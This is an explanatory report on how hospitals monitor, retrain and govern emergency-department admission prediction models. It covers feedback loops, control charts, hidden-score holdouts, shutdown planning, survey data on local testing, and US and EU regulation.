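The false-positive rate rose fastest when the simulated hospital retrained only on its newest records, which is the usual advice for keeping up with change. Including the older, unaffected records slowed the rise, as did more sceptical doctors. Excluding every new patient the model had flagged from each retraining worked best. But for an admission model using Mount Sinai's 0.30 threshold, this would remove about 70 per cent of new admissions from the training data and leave mainly those the model had missed.

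Adam and colleagues made the extreme assumptions that doctors adopt between half and all of the false predictions and that every adopted prediction comes true. They describe the result as a worst case.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, assumed that predictions had far less influence, mostly in the other direction, with correct warnings leading doctors to prevent deaths. They used records of about 130,000 patients from Mount Sinai and Boston. In one simulation, doctors prevented only 5 per cent of the deaths that the model correctly predicted. After the model was retrained once on Boston records, its AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74 and its specificity from 44 to 27 per cent. Removing or marking the affected patients in the records did not fully restore the specificity.

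The fall is steep for so little influence, and a second assumption may explain part of it. Vaid and colleagues also assumed that 1 per cent of the patients whom the model correctly classified as safe would die through neglect. If one patient in ten would normally die, the model's warnings would prevent about 4.5 deaths per 1,000 patients, while neglect would add about four. Those four deaths would be especially misleading as training data, because the patients looked healthy.

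One model can also affect the records that a hospital uses to train another. In a second simulation, doctors used a model's warnings to prevent kidney injuries, which also prevented some later deaths. When the researchers built a new model to predict death, its AUC fell only slightly, from 0.86 to 0.83 at its lowest. At the same level of use, its specificity fell from 63 to 54 per cent.

Emergency departments could have this problem even if no one followed an admission score. Many admission models rely heavily on the acuity level, and after TriageGO's launch nurses assigned a smaller share of patients to level 3 and a larger share to levels 4 and 5. If a hospital already used such a model when it introduced TriageGO, nurses might assign level 4 to a patient they would previously have assigned level 3, and the model would then give that patient a lower admission score for the same condition.

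## Monitoring that would catch a failing model or growing over-trust

No single check would catch every way an admission model can go wrong. A lost data feed can show up within an hour, but a change in whom doctors admit may take weeks to detect. Over-trust is even harder to detect because it can make the usual accuracy figures look better.

Hospitals have tested few of the available checks on models in use. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases up to February 2026 and found only 18 relevant studies of clinical AI after development. Direct evidence from live monitoring was limited and came disproportionately from radiology. Most other methods rest on statistical theory, simulation or expert proposals.

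### Data feeds, inputs and scores

The fastest checks are those on the data feed. A program can count how many recent patients have each vital sign recorded, check that the values are plausible for their units, and measure how long the data took to reach the system. It can also confirm that every arriving patient received a score. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) recommends storing inputs, outputs and errors with matching timestamps, so that staff can later reconstruct what the system did.

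Suppose a department sees 200 patients a day, about eight an hour, and nurses record oxygen levels for 60 per cent of them. The chance that eight patients in a row have no reading is 0.4^8, or about one in 1,500. If the oxygen feed broke, a program could therefore raise the alarm in about an hour. The program would miss a value that arrives on time and within range but whose meaning has changed, such as a complaint code that now covers different patients.

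Some models also produce no score until a patient's record contains enough data. Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, describe a model in Amsterdam that predicts whether an emergency patient's blood culture will grow bacteria. It needs at least 20 per cent of the required vital signs and 20 per cent of the laboratory results. This rule excludes nearly empty records, but the model could still score a patient with most values missing.

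A hospital can also send the same set of test patients through the live system every day. An unchanged model should give them the same scores, so any difference points to altered software. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes a similar check for AI systems that grade the output of other AI systems. Because the test patients stay the same, this check cannot show whether a model still works for the patients arriving now.

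A hospital can track the model's inputs and scores for current patients on control charts, without waiting for outcomes. A control chart plots a figure over time between limits that mark its normal range, and a point outside the limits sets off an alarm. Hospitals have long used these charts for quality control, and *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) explains how to adapt them to AI.

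If a model produces 200 scores a day with a standard deviation of 0.25, the daily average has a standard error of 0.25/√200, or about 0.018. A fault that raised every score by 0.1 would move that average by more than five standard errors, so the chart would probably show it on the first day.

Input charts can also raise alarms about harmless changes. In Amsterdam, the share of patients admitted to hospital drifted outside its control limits, but the accuracy of the blood-culture model did not. A hospital that charts 20 inputs daily, with limits three standard errors either side of the average, should also expect a false alarm about every 19 days by chance alone. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes separate statistical tests for a change in the data and a loss of performance, which would help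 staff tell the two apart.

A missed failure is more dangerous than a false alarm, because charts of inputs and scores show no change when doctors change whom they admit. Tracking how much each input contributes to the scores, as the Southampton researchers did, does not solve this. Feng and colleagues warn that a rise in an input's contribution shows only that its values have changed, and that the input may predict the outcome less well than before.

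### Calibration and sensitivity

Admission models can be checked sooner than models that predict survival, because the hospital usually learns the disposition within a day. The simplest calibration check is to add up the week's predicted probabilities and compare the total with the number of patients admitted. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* applies this "observed minus expected" comparison to the condition of newborn babies.

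The department with 200 visits a day sees 1,400 patients a week and admits 280 of them. If p × (1 − p) averages 0.1 per patient, weekly admissions have a variance of 140 and a standard deviation of about 12. Three standard deviations are about 36 admissions a week, or five a day. A forecast that was consistently seven beds a day too high, similar to the average error in Perth, would probably trigger an alarm in the first week. One that was two beds a day too high would take six or seven weeks to detect.

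A chart of the AUC cannot replace this check, as the Perth results showed. Chi and colleagues found the same pattern in a study that El Arab and colleagues review. Low scores that are too low can cancel out high scores that are too high in the weekly total, so the hospital also needs to compare predicted and actual admissions within bands of scores.

Sensitivity needs a different chart. Suppose the model normally flags 71 per cent of the 280 patients admitted each week. The standard error of the weekly figure is √(0.71 × 0.29 / 280), or 2.7 percentage points, so a limit three standard errors below 71 per cent is about 63 per cent. If the model's sensitivity doesn't change, the weekly figure will fall below this limit by chance only about once in 14 years.

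If the true sensitivity falls to 60 per cent, the chart has about an 84 per cent chance of signalling the fall in any given week. The alarm will probably come in the first week, when the model will miss about 31 more admissions than usual.

The same chart is nearly useless for a small subgroup. Suppose 14 of the 280 admitted patients are frequent visitors. The standard error for this group is 12 percentage points and the limit is 35 per cent, so the chart would detect a fall to 60 per cent only about 3 per cent of the time. An exact calculation, which is better for such small numbers, gives a probability below 2 per cent.

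Pooling several weeks makes each figure more precise, but the hospital waits longer for it. The table uses the same approximation as the 3 per cent figure and assumes that sensitivity falls at the start of a block of weeks.

| Weeks pooled | Admissions in the subgroup | Alarm limit | Chance of catching the fall in one block | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 35% | 3% | 38 weeks |
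| 4 | 56 | 53% | 14% | 29 weeks |
| 8 | 112 | 58% | 34% | 23 weeks |
| 12 | 168 | 60% | 55% | 22 weeks |
| 20 | 280 | 63% | 84% | 24 weeks |

With limits this strict, detecting a fall in the model's performance would take about five months on average at best, and by then the model would have missed about 34 frequent visitors beyond the usual number. A fall that began in the middle of a block would take longer to detect, because the block would also include good weeks from before the fall.

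The hospital could accept more false alarms instead. With eight-week blocks and a limit of two standard errors, the average wait falls to about 11 weeks, and each subgroup produces a false alarm roughly every seven years. A hospital that follows ten subgroups would investigate a false alarm about every eight months, which seems reasonable.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running total instead of using fixed blocks. To detect a fall in sensitivity from 71 to 60 per cent, the chart could use the midpoint, 65.5 per cent, as its reference. Each admitted patient the model missed adds 0.655 to the total, and each one it flagged subtracts 0.345, with the total never going below zero. At the normal sensitivity, the total keeps drifting back towards zero. At 60 per cent, it rises by an average of 0.055 per admission until it crosses the alarm limit.

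*Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* compares four kinds of chart in simulations of how often urologists order unnecessary bone scans. A chart that gives more weight to recent results detected changes fastest. The p-chart, which plots a percentage for each period, as in the sensitivity example, was the slowest. The weekly chart is easy to explain to a department, but other charts are more sensitive.

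In the Amsterdam study, Schinkel and colleagues tested control charts on a model running in emergency departments. From October 2021 to September 2022, the system recorded predictions for 3,035 visits without showing them to physicians. The average AUC was 0.78, and none of the monthly accuracy measures crossed its control limits. They conclude that the model was stable and needed no correction, even though COVID-19 rules and treatment were changing and the model's training data had included no patients with the disease.

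The charts were probably too insensitive to support that conclusion fully. Only about 34 patients a month had positive cultures, and the monthly AUC ranged from 0.68 to 0.86. Since a month at 0.68 raised no alarm, a lasting fall from 0.78 to 0.70 could have looked like ordinary variation for some time. Schinkel and colleagues also take a steady Brier score of 0.10 as a sign of good calibration, but predicting the overall positive rate of 13.4 per cent for every patient would have scored about 0.12, which is only slightly worse. The study shows that monthly charts are practical in an emergency department, but it does not show how quickly they would catch a failure, because no clear failure occurred.

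### Harm to patients

A hospital also needs to count returns within 72 hours that end in admission, early transfers from a ward to intensive care, and deaths after discharge, because these counts can reveal harm to patients that a record of admissions and discharges does not show.

These charts are slow, though. The example department sends home 1,120 patients a week. Suppose 1 per cent of them, about 11 a week, normally return within 72 hours and need admission. The upper control limit is 21. If over-trust leads to one unsafe discharge a day and half of those patients return in time to be counted, the average rises to about 15 a week. The chart would then raise an alarm in only about one week in 20, so doctors might make 140 unsafe discharges before the first alarm.

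A transfer to intensive care within a day of admission gives an earlier warning that staff underestimated a patient's illness. Deaths after discharge take longer to count because many happen outside the hospital, which needs outside records to find them. For outcomes that take a long time to observe, Feng and colleagues suggest monitoring an earlier substitute, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. The substitute can be imperfect because it only has to prompt an investigation.

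Even a clear rise in return visits would not show that the model was the cause. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes reviewing individual AI failures as surgeons review deaths and complications, by reconstructing the case without assigning blame. For an admission score, reviewers would need the inputs, the score, the model version and a record of who saw the score. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, report that some US health systems already send every safety report that might involve clinical AI to a specialist reviewer. They also suggest adding an AI flag to ordinary incident forms, because patients seldom know that AI was used in their care.

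### Measuring how staff rely on the score

The simplest behavioural records show how often staff open the score and how often they then follow it. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) defines the first rate, utilisation, as the share of patients for whom a recommendation enters the decision, and the second, adherence, as the share of those patients for whom the clinician's intended decision matches the recommendation. Low utilisation would have revealed the problem in Leiden within weeks, without a survey.

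As with TriageGO, a high or rising adherence rate could mean that clinicians are using good judgement or that they are deferring to the model. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about predictive models in general. To tell the two apart, a hospital has to record the clinician's judgement before the score appears and the final decision afterwards, then establish whether the clinician or the model was right.

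In an invented example, nurses assess 1,000 patients and initially agree with the model on 800 of them. Of the 200 disputed patients, the model is right on 120 and the nurses are right on 80. The table shows what the nurses do after seeing the score.

| | Switch to the model when it is right | Switch to the model when it is wrong | Final agreement | Mistakes about disputed patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
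| At launch | 60 of 120 | 16 of 80 | 87.6% | 76 |
| A year later, better judgement | 92 of 120 | 8 of 80 | 90.0% | 36 |
| A year later, more deference | 60 of 120 | 40 of 80 | 90.0% | 100 |

Agreement rises by the same amount in both later rows, but mistakes halve in one and increase by a third in the other. The rate of switching to wrong advice rises from 20 to 50 per cent, which is the sign of over-trust. Agreement could also rise without anyone relying more on the model, for instance if more patients have obvious needs.

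Recording a first judgement for every patient would burden staff, and they might start clicking without thinking. The Ontario nurses became worse at identifying patients who would be admitted over years of predicting dispositions. A hospital could instead ask for a first judgement at a random one in ten visits. The example department would then collect 1,000 judgements in 50 days. With 80 cases of wrong advice, the margin of error around a 20 per cent switching rate would be about nine percentage points, small enough to detect a rise to 50 per cent.

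Logging each override with a short reason would help explain the figures. Repeated overrides with the reason "oxygen reading missing" would also identify a broken feed. Override logs alone cannot reveal over-trust, because a clinician who defers to a wrong score records no override.

MARS-ED and the Mount Sinai study show that clinicians in a working department can record their judgement before seeing a score, but neither study used these records for ongoing monitoring. In radiology, Rohren and colleagues (reviewed by El Arab and colleagues) combined radiology reports with expert review of disputed cases and found a probable instance of automation bias. Routinely measuring how much clinicians rely on admission scores is still only a proposal.

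### Keeping the score from influencing its own test

To decide whether the model or the nurse was right, a hospital needs a standard that the score has not influenced, so it cannot use admission or discharge decisions recorded after doctors have seen the score.

Shadow evaluation, in which staff don't see the model's scores, avoids the feedback problem before launch. Hospitals have tested this method more than any other solution. Besides the year-long run in Amsterdam, *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month run of a length-of-stay model on 1,052 admissions at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an English project that used the results of shadow evaluation to configure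 the software and prepare its safety documents.

A shadow evaluation, in which the model scores new patients but nobody sees the scores, can expose a poor model before it affects anyone. El Arab and colleagues cite Kwong and colleagues, who found that a model's accuracy fell markedly when they first ran it this way. A shadow evaluation also gives the hospital a baseline for its control charts and an estimate of how many patients the model will flag. But it cannot measure over-trust, because staff have no scores to rely on, and the baseline becomes less useful as patients and practice change.

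After launch, the hospital can keep hiding the model's predictions for a random sample of patients, which Feng and colleagues consider the best approach statistically. This group shows how accurate the model is when it can't influence staff, and comparing it with the other patients shows how much visible predictions do influence them.

If doctors admit 61 per cent of flagged patients whose scores are hidden and 74 per cent of those whose scores are visible, displaying the score raises admissions by 13 percentage points. If the gap was only three points at launch, staff have come to rely on the score more. Someone still has to review the cases to determine whether the extra admissions were necessary.

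If the example department hid one score in ten, it would collect about 400 hidden flags in three months. A 13-point gap would then be about five standard errors and very unlikely to be due to chance, while a five-point gap would be only about two standard errors. The hidden group would include 28 admissions a week, so a sensitivity chart for that group would need ten weeks of data to be as precise as the weekly chart for the whole department.

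An ethical objection to hiding scores is that the patients affected lose any benefit of the score. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* that hiding no scores can be worse. Retraining on records that the model has altered can spread errors to everyone, whereas hiding some scores limits the harm to a sample of patients.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, with a hidden sample of the right size, the total cost for N patients grows at most in proportion to N^(2/3). The cost of a lasting error in the score grows in proportion to N. Eight times as many patients would therefore raise the cost of a lasting error eightfold, but the upper bound for the hidden-sample cost only fourfold. The proof assumes that the score is useful and that patients' risks keep changing. It compares rates of growth, so it does not establish which approach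 would have the lower total cost for one hospital in one year.

Trials have not shown that displaying admission scores makes patients safer, so it is hard to argue that hiding a few deprives anyone of necessary care. If the score only triggers early bed requests, the example department would lose about 19 correct early requests a week by hiding one score in ten at the Mount Sinai accuracy. The argument is weaker for a tool with good evidence that it detects critical illness, and a hospital should be much more reluctant to hide that tool's warnings.

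A hospital could hide a smaller share of high scores, for example 10 per cent of scores up to 0.9 but only 2 per cent of those above it. In the analysis, each patient whose score was hidden would then count as ten patients in the lower range or 50 in the higher range. If the hospital never hid scores above 0.9, this method could not establish how the model performs in that range when staff have not seen the score.

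Staff may assume that a hidden score is low, so the screen has to make clear that the hospital has withheld it for a quality check. Because patients compete for the same beds, early bed requests for those with visible scores can delay those with hidden scores and exaggerate the scores' apparent benefit. Hiding all scores for alternating fortnights, as Mayo Clinic did, reduces this problem, but changes such as a wave of influenza can still distort the comparison. Feng and colleagues note that hospital quality projects normally allow only minor variations in standard care, so a hospital may need ethical approval before it hides scores at random.

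If a hospital cannot hide scores, it can try to correct for their influence. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) studies models whose warnings lead doctors to give preventive treatment. It shows that a hospital can monitor calibration in untreated patients alone if either of two conditions holds. One is that, among patients with the same score and other recorded characteristics, treatment is unrelated to the outcome they would have had without it. The other is that any difference between untreated patients and everyone else stays constant over time.

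For an admission score, the closest equivalent of an untreated patient is one whose score nobody opened. Staff may open scores mainly for puzzling patients, so the unopened group would not be typical. Suppose that at launch, doctors admit 30 per cent of all patients who score 0.3, but 25 per cent of those whose scores were unopened. If the unopened figure later rises to 35 per cent and the reasons for opening scores have not changed, the rise reflects a real change in calibration. But growing trust is likely to change whose scores staff open. If they eventually open every score, the hospital will have no comparison group when it most needs one.

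In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) simulated a model that predicted unplanned readmission within 30 days, which doctors used to decide who should have a follow-up appointment. After 500 patients, the risk of readmission suddenly rose for some or all patients. The researchers compared a simple monitoring chart that ignored the effect of follow-up with six methods that allowed for it.

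The simple chart detected the change fastest when risk rose for everyone, partly because follow-up had lowered the model's apparent positive predictive value before the change, but it was among the slowest methods in other scenarios. The most sensitive of the other methods tested for overconfident predictions in all patients and in chosen subgroups. Assigning follow-up at random helped only when the change affected the treatment that doctors usually chose less often.

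These results suggest that randomisation is not always worth doing, but they apply less well to admission, which the score can influence directly. The most sensitive method assumes that the records include everything that affects both treatment and outcome. It can also raise an alarm about a small group of patients for whom the model was never well calibrated.

Blinded case review takes more work but is easier to explain. Experienced clinicians read what was known at the time of the decision, without the score or the final disposition, and judge whether the patient needed admission. Feng and colleagues describe an update of a delirium model in which assessors also did not see the model's predictions. Reviewers can also be wrong. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study of AI that extracted quality measures from records, in which human error explained nearly half of the disagreements.

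The sample must include both patients the model flagged and patients it did not, but random selection would be inefficient. In the worst example of over-trust calculated earlier, the department made five unsafe discharges a day, or 35 a week among roughly 1,000 low-scoring patients sent home. Reviewers who read 30 of those patients' records at random would find about one unsafe discharge. They would probably find more by choosing patients whom the nurse or doctor first expected to admit but who went home after a low score.

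Hospitals can also judge the model against outcomes that the score cannot directly alter, such as a transfer to intensive care or death within a set period. These are better standards than disposition, though treatment can still affect them. A 72-hour return that ends in admission is less independent of the score, because a new score on the return visit may influence that admission. Feng and colleagues list this kind of circularity among the biases in monitoring readmission models.

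### From alarm to switch-off

An alarm helps only if someone has to respond to it. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* recommends writing a monitoring plan before launch that specifies baseline performance, alarm thresholds, the people responsible and the criteria for withdrawing the system. Setting these limits in advance also makes an inconvenient alarm harder to explain away.

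Joyce and colleagues recommend that each tool have two owners, one who knows the clinical work it affects and one who knows the technology, even if an outside company supplied the tool. A separate team should oversee the owners, because people who introduced a tool may be slow to conclude that it has failed. These recommendations come from workshops and interviews, not from a trial comparing hospitals that do and don't follow them.

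A dashboard can bring the different checks together. Vanderbilt University's *Human centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (2025) describes nine design sessions with clinicians, leaders and technical experts, followed by eight interviews about a working version. Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative* reports that other US health systems are joining a network to develop the platform. The design work established what staff want to see, but not whether the dashboard helps them catch failures sooner.

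If vital signs stop arriving, the system should hide the affected scores automatically, because waiting for a meeting would expose more patients to wrong scores. The response to a modest shift in the inputs should depend on what the score is for. If it only helps to plan beds, its owner might leave it running for a day while investigating. If it helps doctors decide who can go home, it is safer to hide it first and investigate afterwards, because an unsafe discharge can kill a patient and one more day's use would probably bring little benefit.

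Someone on every shift must have the authority and the means to switch the score off. Rehearsing the shutdown would show whether the score disappears from every screen, including the tracking board and the bed manager's list, or an old value stays visible. It would also show whether any other software still uses the score. The display should state that the score is unavailable, because staff might take a blank as reassurance.

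During the downtime, nurses would triage patients without the score and ward staff would wait for a doctor's decision before preparing a bed. Staff who have relied on early bed requests for years may need practice at this. The hospital should record when the score was unavailable, so that nobody later assumes clinicians saw it during those visits. These visits would also provide a small comparison group, though an unreliable one, since faults do not occur at random.

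Hospitals have acted on what monitoring found. El Arab and colleagues describe how Cook and colleagues tracked use, technical failures and feedback for an imaging system, then changed how it routed images and replaced a model. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts, which shows that a hospital can withdraw a tool quickly. There is little evidence on how reliably hospitals would do this when a fault prompts no complaints.

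### Checks before retraining

Retraining is the wrong response to many alarms. If the oxygen feed breaks, the hospital should repair it, because a model retrained on the broken data would learn to predict without oxygen readings and could be wrong again when they returned. Retraining can also do harm when feedback makes a model look worse than it is. El Arab and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues in which monitoring that accounted for feedback avoided this.

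When the model needs correcting, the smallest adequate change is usually the safest. If admissions have become less common among all kinds of patient, lowering the scores overall may be enough. Feng and colleagues explain that retraining from scratch can correct more complicated changes but is more likely to fit chance patterns in a small set of new records. Training only on recent patients can also make the model lose useful patterns learned from earlier ones.

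Feng, Gossmann and colleagues used past surgical records to test regular retraining of a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. Their chart raised an alarm about the unchanged version during the COVID-19 pandemic, but the regularly retrained version stayed well calibrated. The result supports updating a model when practice changes, but it is less reassuring for an admission model whose scores have already influenced the records.

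For that kind of model, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues would retrain on the patients whose scores were randomly hidden. They reject the easier option of using patients who had a visible score but received no intervention, because those patients are not a random sample. A department that hid one score in ten would have about 7,300 visits with hidden scores after a year. That is far fewer than most published models used, but the department could use them to adjust its existing model without rebuilding it.

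The hospital also has to keep the records used for retraining separate from those used for monitoring. Otherwise the same past results can influence both the new scores and the test of those scores, and the chart's error rates may no longer hold. Before showing staff the new version's scores, the hospital can run it alongside the old one and compare their calibration and sensitivity on patients neither version has learned from. It can also compare results by subgroup, since a gain in average accuracy does not guarantee a gain for every group.

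If the new version passes, the hospital needs to choose its threshold again, because a score of 0.3 may now flag a different share of patients. It also needs new control limits and should keep the old version ready to restore. Staff should know the date of the change, since their experience with the old scores may not reliably help them spot errors in the new ones.

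## Who checks these models: hospital surveys and legal duties

In the United States, whether anyone checks an admission model after launch depends mostly on the hospital that uses it. Federal law treats some clinical software as a medical device but exempts much of the software for planning beds, and industry standards are voluntary. The European Union lists emergency triage systems as high-risk AI, which creates duties for vendors and hospitals, but its lawmakers have moved to postpone them.

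### What hospitals report

The American Hospital Association surveys US hospitals about their computer systems every year. Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals in the 2023 survey, which had a response rate of 58 per cent, and published the results in *Health Affairs* in early 2025. According to Healthcare Dive, 65 per cent of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61 per cent had tested models for accuracy on their own data, and 44 per cent had tested them for bias.

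Local testing was more common at hospitals that built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger system, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Yet 79 per cent of hospitals got models from the company that supplied their patient-record system. Models built elsewhere need local testing most, because an admission model can lose much of its accuracy when used at a different hospital.

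Federal researchers counted responses to the same 2023 survey differently. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 80 per cent of hospitals with predictive models had tested at least a few of them for accuracy, and 73 per cent for bias. The shares that had tested all or most of their models were 63 per cent for accuracy and 44 per cent for bias. These are close to the *Health Affairs* figures, so Nong's team probably counted only hospitals that had tested all or most of their models. If so, Tradeoffs' *Lots of Hospitals Using AI, Few Testing for Bias* (2025) understates testing by presenting 61 per cent as the share that tested for accuracy at all.

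The 2024 survey ran from April to September and had a response rate of 51 per cent. In it, 71 per cent of hospitals reported using predictive AI linked to their patient records. The table shows what those hospitals said about their checks.

| Type of check | All or most models | Some or few models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% |

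Only about 3 per cent of hospitals said that nobody checked their models after launch, assuming the total includes "don't know" answers, as the figures suggest. But at 18 per cent of hospitals, the respondent, typically the chief information officer, did not know whether anyone checked them.

The survey does not measure how good the checks were. A hospital that calculated one AUC a year could truthfully report that it monitored its model, but it would miss most of the failures that a calibration chart or a data-feed alarm would catch. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to adjust for differences in size, region and other characteristics between hospitals that replied and those that did not. If some hospitals did not reply because they had no monitoring to describe, weighting cannot correct for that.

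*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) gives the newest national figures, based on 2,203 hospitals from the 2025 survey, which had a response rate of 55 per cent. Its table puts the use of predictive AI at 69 per cent, though its text gives 66. It found that 57 per cent of hospitals had predictive AI linked to their records, compared with 71 per cent a year earlier. This may not be a real fall, because the 2025 analysis counted hospitals that answered "don't know" as non-users, whereas the earlier one left them out. The paper covers which tools hospitals use and who makes them, but not local testing.

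None of these surveys reports on emergency admission models separately. The closest category is predicting inpatients' health or risks, which 70 per cent of hospitals did in 2025. This category includes sepsis alerts and many other uses.

### What emergency physicians report

*Early Insights Among Emergency Medicine Physicians on Artificial Intelligence* (Shy, Baloescu and colleagues, 2025) covers emergency departments more directly, through a survey answered by 658 members of the American College of Emergency Physicians between September 2024 and February 2025. The abstract gives 15 per cent as the share who reported AI tools for triage, capacity management or staffing, while the detailed results give 13.8 per cent for all operational tools. Only 4.0 per cent reported a triage tool and 4.6 per cent a tool for boarding or capacity.

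Another 57.8 per cent were not sure whether their health system used such tools. The true share of respondents whose systems used them could therefore be anywhere from about 14 per cent to more than 70. Even an exact figure would be weak evidence about the country, because the respondents made up only 1.8 per cent of the college's members and physicians with strong views about AI may have been more likely to reply. Several respondents may also work in the same department, so the survey does not count hospitals.

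Physicians may not need to know about a forecast that goes only to bed managers. But if a score influences which patients they see first, and they don't know that a model produced it, they can't report that the model has gone wrong.

### When US law treats the software as a medical device

If software is a medical device, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require its maker to provide evidence of safety and effectiveness before selling it. The maker must report serious malfunctions, and hospitals must report deaths that the device may have caused. These duties do not apply to software outside the legal definition of a device, which excludes administrative software and some clinical decision support software.

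The administrative exemption covers software for the "administrative support of a health care facility". FDA's *Step 2*, part of its online guide for developers, quotes the law's list of examples, which includes "admissions". The word appears beside billing and appointment schedules and probably refers to the paperwork of admitting patients, so a vendor could not safely rely on it to exempt a prediction of who needs a bed. The exemption more plausibly covers a forecast of total demand, because FDA's *Examples of Software Functions That Are NOT Medical Devices* includes software that manages or schedules hospital rooms and bed spaces.

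Decision-support software is exempt only if it meets four criteria, which the FDA explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance reissued on 29 January 2026. First, it must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. Second, it must work with the kind of medical information that clinicians ordinarily discuss. Third, it must support a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. Fourth, the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

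Most models that score patients once, at triage, would meet the first two criteria, because FDA generally treats a single set of vital signs as medical information. The agency treats hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings as a pattern, which makes software that analyses them a device. A model that kept updating its admission score from repeated readings could therefore fall under FDA's rules even if a triage-only version did not.

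The fourth criterion is the main obstacle for triage software. FDA does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet it, because the user is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning. The guidance also cites automation bias, which FDA expects to increase when people must act urgently. This concern is reasonable, but clinicians in the German wound experiment accepted wrong advice even without time pressure, so more time alone does not solve the problem.

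FDA's examples do not include a general admission score, but several are similar. Software that predicts heart-failure hospitalisation from measurements such as daily heart rate and blood pressure is a device, and so is a stroke tool that indicates whether to transfer a patient to a specialist centre. FDA would not enforce device rules against certain software that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event, but it would if the software predicted that risk for the next 24 hours. By analogy, a tool that recommends an acuity level is probably a device, and so is a score meant to help doctors decide whom to send home. The same score would probably not be a device if its maker intended it only for bed managers.

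The 2022 version of the guidance counted time-critical use against software under the third criterion. On 6 January 2026, FDA removed most of that language and made time pressure a factor under the fourth criterion, as Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026* explains. National Law Review pointed out that a reference to time pressure remained under the third criterion, perhaps by oversight, and FDA deleted it later that month. Some of FDA's examples still cite both criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that FDA did not ask for public comment, which they consider unusual for changes of this size.

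FDA also no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives only one recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This probably makes little difference to triage tools, since software for urgent decisions still fails the fourth criterion.

FDA recommends that, to meet the fourth criterion, software should tell the user about missing, corrupted or unexpected data, which would help with silent failure. However, the guidance is not binding, and a vendor that sells its score as an administrative tool does not need to meet this criterion.

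### Transparency and discrimination rules

Since January 2025, a federal rule called HTI-1 has required companies that sell certified patient-record systems to give users 31 kinds of information about each predictive model they supply, including its intended use, its training data and how they tested its validity and fairness. A hospital could use this to learn, for instance, whether a model had ever been tested externally. The rule does not set a minimum accuracy or require these companies to provide the same information about models that the hospital built or bought elsewhere.

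In December 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services proposed removing these disclosure requirements. A hospital should check whether the change is final before relying on the rule. Either way, it can require the same disclosures in its contract.

Hospitals have a separate duty under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Since May 2025, they have had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their "patient care decision support tools" use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the underlying 2024 rule that concerned gender identity, but it left the duty on decision tools in place.

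Admission models commonly use age and sex, so the duty would cover many of the models that inform care. It would probably not cover a forecast of total bed demand, because the rule concerns clinical decisions. It would also leave out part of the problem the Dallas researchers found in language models. The law does not protect people for visiting an emergency department often, although a history of psychiatric emergencies may be evidence of a disability.

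### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". A tool that recommends an acuity level clearly belongs in this category. A list that ranks waiting patients for a senior doctor probably does too, because it affects who gets care first.

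A bed-planning forecast probably falls outside the listing. The Act's preamble justifies the listing by the critical decisions that the listed systems make about life and health. If a Dutch hospital adopted a system like the one at University College London Hospitals and gave its bed managers only the expected number of admissions, that number would not determine how urgently any patient is seen. An early bed request for a named patient is harder to classify, because it affects when that patient reaches a ward but need not change the order of treatment in the emergency department.

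The Act exempts some listed systems that only perform preparatory tasks, but not those that profile people. Using personal data to predict something about a person's health generally counts as profiling under EU law. If an individual admission score counted as triage, its vendor could not avoid the duties by describing it as preparatory.

A system can also be high-risk because it is a medical device that needs an outside body's approval. Both routes depend largely on the purpose stated by the provider, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed under its own name. A hospital that builds its own model is both the provider and the deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system. A hospital that buys a bed-planning tool and repurposes it for triage can also become its provider and take on all of a provider's duties.

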